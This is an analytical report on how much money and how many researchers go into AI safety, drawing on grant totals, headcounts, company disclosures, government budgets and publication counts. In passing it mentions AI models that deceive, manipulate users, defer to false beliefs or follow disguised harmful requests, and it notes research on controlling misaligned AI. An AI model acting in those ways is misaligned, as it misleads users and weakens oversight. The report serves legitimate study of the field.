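Adding up grants also requires deciding which funders to include. McAleese left out Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, because he thought it was small and got much of its money from Open Philanthropy. By 2025 this was a large omission. According to *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, Longview directed over $50 million that year, though some of it went to work on nuclear weapons and other risks.

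He also looked at Founders Pledge, whose members are entrepreneurs, but left it out because he decided that its giving had little to do with AI safety. This omission hardly matters, since Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) lists five grants worth a little over $1 million together. The largest pays the research group FAR.AI $500,000 to test whether AI models will manipulate people.

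How grants are classified makes a moderate difference to the total. McAleese classed $13.2 million of SFF's $19.9 million in grants for 2024 as AI safety, or 66%. For 2025, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) classes about $29 million of $34.3 million as AI, or 84%. SFF may have changed its priorities, but two people sorting the same list would probably also disagree about some grants. Applying the higher share to 2024 would raise McAleese's figure to nearly $17 million.

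### The FTX Future Fund

In February 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, launched the FTX Future Fund, a foundation. McAleese estimates that it had given about $20 million to AI safety by June and $32 million by August. For comparison, Open Philanthropy gave $46 million in all of 2023, according to its public records. The Future Fund's grants included $5 million to Ought, a nonprofit research lab, to build an AI research tool called Elicit; $1.5 million for theoretical work on alignment at Cornell University; and $250,000 for a survey of AI researchers by AI Impacts.

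FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and the fund closed. Many recipients had to return money they received after 11 August. McAleese therefore left out grants made after 1 August, and warned that even the $32 million might be too high, because some earlier grants may never have reached their recipients.

The Future Fund became one of the largest donors in the field and then disappeared, all within nine months. The total could recover because SFF gave more, awarding about $30 million for AI safety in 2023, nearly as much as the Future Fund had. But SFF's money came mainly from Tallinn, and in McAleese's figures it gave less than half as much in 2024.

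The field still depended heavily on Open Philanthropy in 2024. Without the foundation's grants that year, McAleese's total would have fallen from $111 million to $48 million. With the foundation's own figure, the drop would have been from $216 million to the same $48 million. A large total spread over many grantees can therefore be quite fragile if most of it comes from one family's fortune. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna have provided most of Open Philanthropy's money.

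### Giving in 2025 and 2026

Giving grew much faster after McAleese's last update. Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025, up from $168 million. Its technical safety team made more than 200 AI grants that year, totalling $157 million. In March 2026, Coefficient Giving warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically that year because staff would spend time helping to set up new organisations. But by September, it expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It had committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

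The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* compiles figures for the main philanthropic funders, as of August 2026. The table below, in millions of dollars, leaves out the Long-Term Future Fund and AISTOF (a fund that pools several donors' money) because each has a figure for only one of the two years.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 | The foundation's own forecast |
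| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 | Growth from January to June, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | A guess based on a plan for all its causes |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 | A job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 | Middle of an announced range |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 | No basis given |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | A guess; no published total |
| Manifund | 6 | 6 | Grants from January to June, doubled |
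| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 4 | A plan to give ten times its first $400,000 |
| **Total** | **541** | **1,780** | |

These figures are rougher than McAleese's. The $400 million for Coefficient Giving is the sum of public grants from two of its funds. It is higher than the foundation's own figure of $351 million, probably because the funds also support policy work and projects on other risks. Longview's $60 million is everything it directed in 2025, including its work on nuclear weapons. Some money also appears twice, when one funder in the table gives to another.

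The 2026 entry for SFF is probably too high for AI alone, because the $20 million to $40 million the fund planned to give includes new rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. The main round, where most AI projects would apply, was planned at $14 million to $28 million. *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* gave September 2026 as the expected date for that round's recommendations, so only planned amounts were available for the August table.

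The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* introduced matching pledges, which the funder pays only if outside donors also give to the project. If those donors give less than expected, some of SFF's $34.3 million total for 2025 will stay with the funder.

Coefficient Giving would provide about three-quarters of the money in the table for 2025 and 56% for 2026, so the field will depend less on one foundation if the forecasts are right. But most of the expected change comes from Longview and the OpenAI Foundation, whose entries are based on a doubled half-year figure and a guess.

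### When grantees will spend the money

Coefficient Giving describes its totals as commitments, many of which will pay for work in later years. The foundation approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. It also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be misaligned, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI. If paid evenly, the Redwood and Epoch grants would come to about $58 million a year, but they add $138 million to the total for the year of the award.

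The money takes time to become research, as FAR.AI's funding shows. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support to Scale Frontier AI* (2026) describes commitments made in 2025 by Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF and other funders. FAR.AI had 15 researchers and planned to have more than 30 within a year. At the $300,000 per person that Farquhar assumed for company researchers, 30 people would cost $9 million a year, so $30 million could pay for the research team for over three years. FAR.AI also runs events and training, which will use up some of the money sooner.

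If grantees spend half of Coefficient Giving's money in the year of the award and half in the next year, their spending from these grants would be about $260 million in 2025 and about $675 million in 2026. The growth is still very large, but the 2026 figure is a third lower than the $1 billion in commitments.

### The OpenAI Foundation's pledges

The gap between an announcement and research on AI safety is much wider at the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. In 2025 it committed $25 billion to health research and what it calls AI resilience, but did not say how quickly it would give the money away (Euronews, 2025). By then its first round of grants under its new name had awarded $40.5 million to 208 American community organisations for their general work. The bulletin's figure of zero for AI safety in 2025 can therefore be right even though the Foundation had started making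 grants.

In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation committed to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and other programmes, a commitment repeated in its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. That would be a sharp increase for the nonprofit. According to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*, its tax filings showed $51 million in expenses in 2018 and only $3.3 million in 2019, after OpenAI had moved its operations into a company.

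Only part of the OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience programme would count as AI safety under McAleese's definition. The Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* lists engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. OpenAI says the model safety work will support independent testing, industry standards and basic research. The Foundation has been quicker to announce large sums for health. In September, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million in grants for scientific datasets.

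The bulletin's $250 million for 2026 is a quarter of the planned $1 billion. If AI resilience received that much and the Foundation divided it equally between the four areas, model safety would get about $63 million. Work on pandemics and cybersecurity may also reduce the harm that AI could do, so a broader definition of AI safety would justify a higher figure. No definition would justify using the full $25 billion, because it has no timetable and much of it is for health.

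In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI committed $7.5 million, separately from the Foundation, to the Alignment Project, a fund for research outside the leading AI companies. This is small compared with the Foundation's plans, but all of it is for technical AI safety.

### Donors from Anthropic

Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away most of their wealth, and some of its staff have pledged shares in the company. The bulletin has no row for these donors. Any money they give through Longview or Coefficient Giving will appear in those funders' totals, but direct gifts to research groups may not appear anywhere until the recipients publish accounts.

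It is also unclear from the pledges how much will go to AI safety rather than global health or another cause. The money won't fund any research until the owners have sold their shares and given the proceeds away. Coefficient Giving is preparing for a wave of new donors but says it is unclear how much money will arrive, or when. It is already making larger grants, partly so that organisations will have the staff and plans to use such money well.

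### Comparing the grants with 2016

Farquhar's total for 2016 was $6.56 million, or about $5 million without the $1.6 million for researchers at companies. McAleese's total for 2024 is 22 times the smaller amount, or 43 times with Coefficient Giving's own figure. Neither multiple is adjusted for inflation.

The comparison is inexact because grant totals and budgets don't count the same money. In 2016 MIRI depended heavily on individual donors, so a count of foundation grants would have missed much of its $1.75 million budget. A count for 2024 would also miss individual gifts and academic research that no safety funder supported, but it would include money committed that year for later years.

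These problems are too small to explain the difference. Even if grantees spent only half of McAleese's $111 million during 2024, that would be more than eight times Farquhar's total for 2016, including company researchers. Adding company teams to the 2024 figure would make the difference larger.

The April 2016 claim that the world spent "well under $10 million a year" was probably out of date within three years. 80,000 Hours counted $40 million for 2019. Even if grantees spent only half of that within the year, the field spent about $20 million, or three times the 2016 total.

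## Counting researchers and estimating what companies spend

Grant databases leave out most safety researchers at AI companies because the companies pay them directly, but a headcount can include them. The usual method is to list the organisations that do AI safety work, estimate how many full-time equivalents (FTE) each one employs on it, and add up the estimates for each year. Multiplying the headcount by the cost of a researcher gives an estimate of spending.

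McAleese, who compiled the grant totals for 2024, has made two such counts. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) put the number of full-time researchers at 400, when people in the field commonly put it at around 100. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) raised the figure to 1,100. The growth rates below come from curves he fitted to his data for 2010 to 2025.

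| Kind of work | FTE, 2022 estimate | FTE, 2025 estimate | Fitted growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | 600 | 21% |
| Non-technical | 100 | 500 | about 30% |
| **Total** | **400** | **1,100** | |

He found organisations partly with an AI search tool. For each one, he looked at the staff page on its website, LinkedIn and published work, then made what he called "an intuitive guess" at its size. The largest technical entry is the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, with 50 full-time equivalent staff. More than half of the technical organisations have five people or fewer.

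Non-technical work probably didn't grow fivefold in three years. Organisations that already existed in 2022 account for 294 of the 489 FTE in McAleese's table for 2025. If they had employed only 100 people between them in 2022, they would have had to triple in size. More likely, he missed many of them the first time or defined the field more narrowly. The 30% growth rate is also hard to interpret, because he found that a straight line fitted the non-technical data well, and percentage growth falls over time when the same number of people is added each year.

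Some of the non-technical entries are too high. McAleese put Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at 25 FTE, but a researcher there guessed that only about a quarter of its work concerned the governance of very advanced AI. McAleese agreed that he could lower the figure.

### Headcounts for earlier years

A reader of McAleese's 2025 count noticed that it had more than 100 technical researchers for 2016, while his 2022 estimate for that year was fewer than 50. Another reader, who had been around in 2015, remembered at most 30 people doing research on existential risk from AI that year, but McAleese's new chart had about 50.

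McAleese agreed that the figure for 2015 was too high and explained why. In 2022 he had assumed that each organisation began with one person and grew linearly to its current size. In 2025 he more simply gave each organisation its current size for every year since its founding. He therefore counted 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in every year from 2010, although Farquhar found only three or four there at the end of 2016.

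The choice of rule has a large effect. Applying both rules to the organisations on McAleese's 2025 list gives these numbers of technical FTE:

| Year | Current size since founding | Straight-line growth from one person |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 56 | 25 |
| 2016 | 108 | 34 |
| 2022 | 386 | 158 |
| 2025 | 604 | 604 |

For 2016, assuming straight-line growth gives an estimate much closer to the other evidence. It puts MIRI at seven people, and Farquhar listed seven research fellows there at the end of that year. It still puts DeepMind at about 13, and using Farquhar's lower figure would reduce the total to about 25. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours has put the number of technical researchers in 2017 at about 30. The true number for 2016 was probably somewhat higher than the total here, because the list leaves out most of the university researchers whom FLI was funding that year. These figures all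 fit Wiblin's estimate that fewer than 100 people worked directly on the problem.

Straight-line growth works badly for 2022. It gives about half of the 300 people McAleese estimated at the time, probably because many organisations that opened in 2021 and 2022 hired quickly and then levelled off.

The field probably grew a good deal faster than McAleese's 2025 post suggests, because it started smaller. An increase from 108 people in 2016 to 604 in 2025 requires growth of 21% a year, the same as his fitted rate, while an increase from 34 to 604 requires 38% a year.

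McAleese's 2022 model predicted 484 technical FTE for 2025, a fifth below his new estimate, though part of the difference is because the new estimate uses a longer list. He also thought the number could reach 1,000 by the end of the 2020s. If it grows 21% a year, it would pass that level in 2028.

### People missing from the lists

The reader who noticed the changes to 2016 suspected that each time McAleese updates his list, he adds people who had already been working on the problem for years. If that continues, the reader argued, the 2025 count is probably 50% to 100% too low, which would mean roughly 900 to 1,200 technical FTE. But most of the revision for 2016 came from changing the rule. Under the old rule, even the longer 2025 list gives only 34 people for 2016, which is consistent with McAleese's 2022 estimate.

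There is better evidence that he missed people within the organisations he listed. He put the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley at 10 FTE in 2025, while a researcher there estimated 18. In 2022, McAleese had counted 40 people from the centre's website, including 21 graduate students and 11 interns. The centre may have changed in size since then, but the count depends mainly on whether doctoral students are considered researchers.

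The same Berkeley researcher objected that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations, which is a smaller group than people working on AI safety. Many academics study the same problems without using the label, and several Chinese research groups were missing from the count. McAleese agreed that his number was only a proxy for the size of the field. Someone who divides their time between ordinary research on language models and new alignment methods isn't counted.

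These problems leave a wide margin of error. Another estimate, based on McAleese's 2022 data with small changes, was 267 technical FTE, with a 90% confidence interval from 110 to 552.

Company staff are the hardest to count. McAleese's technical list has 40 FTE at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. One reader was surprised by the low numbers for Anthropic and DeepMind, and another thought DeepMind's team had more than 40 people. McAleese replied that he judged team sizes partly from published research and included only teams working full-time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. He conceded that many other employees at these companies might work on safety some of the time.

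In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson tried to get better figures. The labs had declined to give her staff numbers, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Her column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), described investment in safety roles as looking like "a rounding error" beside the money spent on making AI more powerful. According to Mint's reprint, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Glass.ai identified 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3.4% of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees.

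McAleese lists 105 FTE at these companies, including 20 in governance roles, and none at xAI. Glass.ai used a broader definition that included temporary fellows, participants in bug bounty programs, and staff who try to stop chatbots from harming users' mental health. By McAleese's definition, 373 may well be too high.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low, but again gave no numbers. Glass.ai had found 119 safety staff at Anthropic. Anthropic replied that safety was part of the work of all its key teams, and that the estimate "materially understates" how many people reduce risks from advanced AI as their day job. This may be true, but outsiders can't check it. The share of staff working on a problem is also an imperfect guide to what a company achieves. Olson notes that the core team for DeepMind's Nobel-winning work on protein folding had about a dozen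 people, in a company of about 4,000.

80,000 Hours gives a higher figure for the whole field, a few thousand people. It is hard to reach that figure from McAleese's lists. Doubling his technical count and adding the extra company staff whom Glass.ai found gives only about 2,000, even with some people counted twice. 80,000 Hours presumably also includes work on risks that McAleese did not try to cover.

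Its earlier profile of the problem, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, used a narrower count. In a discussion of the profile, the author said the estimate covered only people working directly on AI safety. It left out people still training for such work and the author's own time writing about it.

*What do I mean by AI Safety?* quotes a passage from the 80,000 Hours website that compares the few thousand people with the 3,000 to 4,000 employees of one environmental charity, the Nature Conservancy, and the more than 8,000 at the World Health Organisation. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but the first figure covers only people focused on particular risks, while the other two cover all staff, including accountants and fundraisers.

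### Turning headcount into money

McAleese estimated company spending in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. He multiplied the size of each safety team by the typical salary and then by two:

*annual cost* = *team size* × *gross salary* × 2.

The factor of two covers payroll taxes, health insurance, offices, travel and computing. He based it on the tax returns of two nonprofits. MIRI's total expenses were 1.6 times its wages, and Redwood Research's were 3.3 times. His inputs from 2023 are below, with a rough calculation that uses the midpoint of each team size range.

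| Company | Team size | Salary | Cost per person | Cost at middle team size | McAleese's range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 5–20 | $200,000 | $400,000 | $5.0 million | $1.6–15 million |
| OpenAI | 5–20 | $290,000 | $600,000 | $7.5 million | $2.9–20 million |
| Anthropic | 10–40 | $360,000 | $600,000 | $15.0 million | $6.2–32 million |
| Conjecture | 5–15 | $150,000 | $300,000 | $3.0 million | $1.2–5.5 million |
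| **Total** | **25–95** | | | **$30.5 million** | **$19–54 million** |

McAleese's own central estimate is $32 million. It differs a little from the rough calculation because he used a program that draws many random values from each range and combines them. He also didn't apply his formula of twice the salary to Anthropic, where it would give $720,000. Using that amount raises the rough total to $33.5 million.

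The factor of two affects the estimate about as much as the team sizes do. The middle team sizes cost about $27 million with MIRI's ratio of 1.6 and about $55 million with Redwood's 3.3, which is slightly more than the top of McAleese's range. McAleese thought his estimate was probably too low, because both ratios come from nonprofits and he expected companies such as OpenAI to spend much more on computing.

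The estimate for 2023 is 20 times Farquhar's $1.6 million for company researchers in 2016. McAleese's middle team sizes add up to 60 people, about 11 times as many as Farquhar's figure implies. The rest of the increase comes from a higher assumed cost per person, which averages a little over $500,000 instead of $300,000.

The companies don't publish pay or computing costs for their safety teams, so for 2026 the same formula can only show how much the estimate depends on those two figures. The table below starts with Glass.ai's count of 373 people. The $500,000 salary and the computing cost are both assumptions. The computing cost is based on renting an H200, an Nvidia chip for AI work, at $3 an hour and running it all year.

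| Illustration for 373 people | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| Salary of $360,000, doubled | $269 million |
| Salary of $500,000, doubled | $373 million |
| The same, plus 8 chips per person | $451 million |
| The same, plus 100 chips per person | $1.35 billion |

Doubling the salary already allows for some computing, so the last two rows count a little of it twice. Even so, companies could be spending several hundred million dollars on safety or well over a billion with the same staff. A headcount is therefore a poor basis for estimating what the largest companies spend, unless they also reveal how much computing power their safety researchers use.

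### What companies have disclosed

In 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured to research on aligning very capable AI. OpenAI didn't put a dollar value on the promise, but it could have been worth far more than the team's salaries. Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion in OpenAI that year. If OpenAI had spent just $1 billion on computing, a fifth of it would have been $200 million, about six times McAleese's estimate for all four companies.

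OpenAI dissolved the team within a year, and both leaders left. Counting the promise as spending would therefore probably be a serious mistake.

OpenAI lost many other safety staff. In August 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a former researcher's claim that nearly half of its staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left. In late 2023, OpenAI had set up another team, Preparedness, to track catastrophic risks from its most advanced models. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reports that a senior official responsible for such risks left, as did Lilian Weng, who led safety work, and John Schulman, who led alignment work. In April 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* reported that OpenAI had disbanded safety-focused teams. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his "vibes" did not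 fit much of traditional AI safety.

The losses continued in the autumn of 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers in the same week that David Robinson, who led the writing of its safety reports, resigned in protest.

Departures from one company don't necessarily make the field smaller. Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. A headcount that added him at Anthropic without removing him from OpenAI would count him twice. Closing a team doesn't necessarily shrink the field either, since its members may continue the same work elsewhere in the company.

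Estimates can depend heavily on who counts as safety staff. In an August 2026 post, Anthropic described moving about 150 product engineers that year to work on security, reliability and privacy. Counting all of them would more than double Glass.ai's figure of 119 safety staff at Anthropic. At the $600,000 per person in McAleese's model, they would cost $90 million a year, nearly three times his estimate for all four companies in 2023.

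Only part of this work is AI safety as McAleese used the term. Stopping criminals or foreign governments from stealing a powerful model could prevent severe harm, but keeping a service running usually does not, and McAleese explicitly excluded privacy. If the engineers were divided equally between the three tasks and only the security work counted, the transfer would add 50 people and $30 million. The company could make this transfer without hiring anyone or raising its total budget.

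Counting all the money invested in a firm that sells safety products as one year's spending would overstate its research, because the firm may take years to spend it. When McAleese made his estimate, Conjecture had raised $25 million in venture capital, but he put the cost of its safety team at only about $3 million a year. His 2025 headcount includes 29 FTE at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and three each at the AI security firms Lakera, Gray Swan AI and Virtue AI. At Conjecture's cost per person, these 38 people would cost about $11 million a year.

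### When AI systems do the research

Headcounts measure effort less well once AI systems do some of the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned AI agents to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception, giving in to a user's false beliefs, and following harmful requests disguised to get past safeguards.

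The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model. Each one read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote the code and trained a small model for about half an hour on one H200 chip. A separate program then scored the result on safety tests and rejected methods that made the model significantly less capable. Five agents worked on each kind of behaviour for up to 48 hours and could learn from one another's results. In total, the agents produced 1,601 methods.

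Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in technical AI safety for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. They covered seven of the ten behaviours, and on all seven the agents' best method did better than the best human idea. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. The comparison favoured the agents, though, because the human researchers could not test and improve their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts on each problem, so luck probably raised their scores.

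An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips used for training, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. If five agents had worked the full 48 hours on each of the ten behaviours, their 2,400 hours would have cost $9,600, compared with $360,000 at the human rate. That is more hours than a full-time employee works in a year, but a headcount would not include the agents.

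Neither amount is a good measure of how much research the agents did. An hour of an agent's time isn't equivalent to an hour of a researcher's time, partly because the agents often tried variations on one idea. When they worked on stopping models from giving in to users' beliefs, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own answers after removing those that deferred to the user. Pricing the agents' time at the human rate would count each variation as a new idea.

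Training would add $7,200, nearly as much as the agents themselves cost, if each agent kept one chip busy throughout those runs at the assumed price of $3 an hour. Chen and colleagues also ran 24 agents for a week on much larger models, which need more computing for each experiment. As agents take over more of the work, spending estimates based on the number of employees will leave out a growing part of the cost.

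In another experiment, closer to the work AI companies do on their own products, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the corrected model scored 65% on a test covering the ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. If companies can replace some of that training with a cheaper automated process, they might do more safety work while spending less on it.

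So far the evidence covers only problems that researchers can measure with existing tests. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to open-ended research, where nobody can reliably score answers. They also expect some failures to appear only when AI systems work for days at a time. Studying those failures would require long and expensive experiments, so computing could become a much larger share of safety research costs even if agents remain cheap.

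## Government money, academic research and the share of publications

Headcounts and grant totals miss much of the research on reliable AI that governments and universities pay for, because many of the researchers don't call it AI safety. Including this work could add a few million dollars to Farquhar's total for 2016 or multiply it by more than ten, depending on how much of it one considers relevant to severe harm.

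### Public money in the United States

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research at universities, opened a programme on safe machine learning in February 2023. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) offered $20 million, half in 2023 and half in 2024, for about nine projects a year. Open Philanthropy gave $5 million of this, and the other $15 million was public money.

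The NSF asked for ways to make AI systems robust to extreme events, to monitor them for unsafe behaviour and to interpret their internal logic. It was also concerned about systems "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to what AI safety researchers call misalignment. It excluded research on defending systems against attackers, as well as projects in which safety was only a by-product of better performance.

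Most of the first awards went to work on more immediate problems. The NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 projects, including one on power grids in rare conditions, one on stress-testing the software of self-driving cars and one on supervising robots. Only two, one at Harvard and one at UCLA with the University of Illinois, deal mainly with generative AI. McAleese counted the programme's full $10 million a year as AI safety. Counting only those two projects would give about $2 million of the first awards, if all the awards were the same size. The projects could last three or four years, so the full $10.9 million comes to about $3 million a year.

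A larger American scheme may follow. According to Granted AI, a website for grant applicants, the NSF and the military research agency DARPA planned to launch a forum called AI Forge in summer 2026 and to award several grants a year of roughly $750,000 to $3 million for university projects.

### The UK's AI Security Institute

In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. It is unclear how many years the money was meant to cover, but the sum was large for the field. Open Philanthropy's public grants for AI safety came to $46 million that year.

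The taskforce grew into the AI Security Institute. DSIT, then the government's science department, budgeted £66 million for the institute in 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported the same four-year total, £240 million.

£60 million a year is about $80 million at $1.34 to the pound. That is twelve times Farquhar's total for the whole world in 2016, and more than the $63.6 million that McAleese found in Open Philanthropy's grants for 2024. The institute says it has recruited over 100 technical staff, compared with 50 in McAleese's headcount.

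The budget is flat in cash terms, so inflation will reduce what it can buy. The amount could also change, because Andy Burnham's government decided in 2026 to disband DSIT. Computer Weekly reports that Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, asked for reassurance that the institute could keep up its momentum during the reorganisation, which he expected to take a year.

The UK government says UK Research and Innovation, its main research funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over the same four years, nearly seven times the institute's budget. Some of that may also pay for safety research.

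### The Alignment Project

The institute also gives grants to outside researchers. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million fund that offers grants of up to £200,000 for work such as preventing misuse and protecting critical systems from failure.

The Alignment Project is larger and pays only for alignment research. It had just over £15 million when it opened in July 2025, according to the AI Security Institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). By February 2026 it had grown to £27 million and awarded grants to some 60 projects in eight countries, or about £450,000 per project. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists the funders. They include:

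- government bodies in Britain and Australia
- the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research
- OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services
- philanthropic funders such as Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund.

OpenAI's contribution of £5.6 million was about a fifth of the £27 million total. The government did not publish the other contributions, so the public share is unknown. Adding the whole £27 million to the institute's budget and to the totals for philanthropic funders would probably count some of it two or three times.

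In February the government expected to open a second round in the summer. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* later said that the £27 million had been awarded in the first round and that a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely, though the institute expected to run other academic grants. The £27 million was therefore a single large round of funding rather than a yearly amount.

Canada's part in the project is small. Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta, reports that four Canadian researchers received grants through the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme. The two at Amii each get $165,000 for one year, with an option to extend for a second. If the other two grants are the same size, the four total $660,000 a year.

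Public money has become a large part of the field's funding since 2023. Farquhar's table for 2016 has no row for government bodies, but governments were already funding a great deal of university research in computer science, some of which may have helped with AI safety.

### Leech's estimate of the academic contribution

Gavin Leech made the best-known attempt to estimate academia's contribution in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, written in 2020 when he was a PhD student. He argued that academics in neighbouring fields contribute at least as much, to within an order of magnitude, as the people who work on AI safety by name. There were only about 100 people in the latter group. Leech found 94 people who had posted on the field's main research forum since late 2018, 37 of whom worked on AI safety full-time as far as he knew, and a review of the 2019 literature covered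 about 110 researchers.

By comparison, he estimated that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. Some research on making AI more capable also makes current systems safer. A system that noise can easily break, for example, is both less useful and less safe. Some research on the safety of current systems should in turn help with much more advanced ones. Leech put this in a formula for the share of academic AI research that is relevant to controlling very advanced AI:

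*SR* = (*C* × *CS* × *SL*) + (*S* × *SL*).

*C* is the share of academic AI work on capabilities, and *S* is the share on the safety of current systems. *CS* is the part of capabilities work that also helps with current safety, and *SL* is the part of current safety work that also helps in the long term. Multiplying *SR* by the number of academics gives the number of people doing relevant work. Leech then assumed that their work was 80% less effective than work aimed directly at the problem.

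Suppose, purely for illustration, that 80% of academic AI research is about capabilities and 2% about current safety, that 5% of the capabilities work also helps with safety, and that 20% of all this safety work is useful in the long term. Then *SR* is 1.2%, and 1,080 of 90,000 academics do relevant work. Two-thirds of them are capabilities researchers who may not think of their work as safety. Leaving them out reduces the number to 360.

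The table converts these academics into an equivalent number of dedicated researchers. The 10% and 98% discounts come from a commenter who was unsure how much less useful research is when its author does not have severe risks in mind. The commenter would not have been too surprised by either number.

| Discount | Current safety research only (360 people) | With overlapping capabilities research (1,080 people) |
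|---|---|---|
| 10% | 324 | 972 |
| 80% | 72 | 216 |
| 98% | 7 | 22 |

The result depends much more on the discount than on the exact number of academics. Leech's high estimate of that number is only 23% above his low one, while raising the discount from 10% to 98% reduces the result by a factor of 45. At Leech's discount of 80%, academia matches 100 dedicated researchers if only 0.56% of its AI research is relevant. His conclusion is therefore hard to avoid if one accepts that discount, but he had no measurement to support the 80% figure. Leech said he had high confidence that academia's contribution was notable, but low confidence in his particular estimates.

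### Objections to the estimate

Buck Shlegeris, who now runs Redwood Research, gave Leech about a 30% chance of being roughly right. He thought the central problems probably require people deliberately trying to solve them, and guessed that dedicated researchers did about 70% of the work by value. If so, for every 100 dedicated researchers, academia contributed as much as 43 more would have. To get that result in the illustration above, the discount would have to be 88% without the capabilities researchers, or 96% with them.

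Shlegeris also used Leech's own examples against him. Leech had listed nine academic contributions from about two decades, including inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what someone wants from their behaviour, and adversarial training, in which a system learns from inputs designed to fool it. He had then named two pieces of dedicated work from 2019 alone that he considered more significant. Leech replied that the nine were only those he had happened to come across, and that a systematic search would find more.

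Leech and his critics disagreed particularly about verification, which was an established academic field well before 2016. One commenter argued that proving that a system meets its specification is of little use until someone can write the specification, and that nobody knows how to state mathematically that an AI system "doesn't manipulate us". Another pointed out that Stanford and Carnegie Mellon were trying to apply such methods to AI safety. The first commenter's objection seems right for the most advanced systems, but weaker for one that controls a vehicle or a power grid, where engineers can specify many of the dangerous states.

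Adding up all relevant work can also hide gaps. If safe AI requires both robustness and alignment, a lot of robustness research does not make up for a shortage of alignment research. Academic work that improves safety a little but makes AI much more capable could increase the risk.

Todd, of 80,000 Hours, agreed with Leech's central point but said that almost every cause benefits from research done for other reasons, so counting such research lowers AI safety's priority only if AI safety benefits more than other causes do. He thought that counting it probably made AI safety look less neglected relative to climate change, but perhaps not relative to other very small fields. Leech did not think his estimate changed the priority of AI safety, because the field was still tiny compared with investment in AI capabilities.

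### Counting papers

Publication counts can replace Leech's guess at the share of AI research that is about safety. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), part of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found about 30,000 articles on AI safety from 2017 to 2022. According to ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, these made up only 2% of AI research, although the number published each year grew by 315%. DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) puts the yearly number at around 1,800 at the start of that period and over 7,000 at the end.

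ETO defines AI safety as research on making AI systems do what they are intended to do in the real world, with few harmful side effects. This covers robustness, explainability, bias, alignment, monitoring, testing, and how people interact with AI. It excludes most research on privacy, theoretical arguments about ethics, and studies of indirect effects, such as whether AI might destabilise governments.

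ETO's definition is broader than Farquhar's in most respects, but it excludes research agendas and is less likely to cover public policy papers, even when they discuss safety. Strategy made up 23% of Farquhar's total for 2016, and much of it would probably not qualify under ETO's definition.

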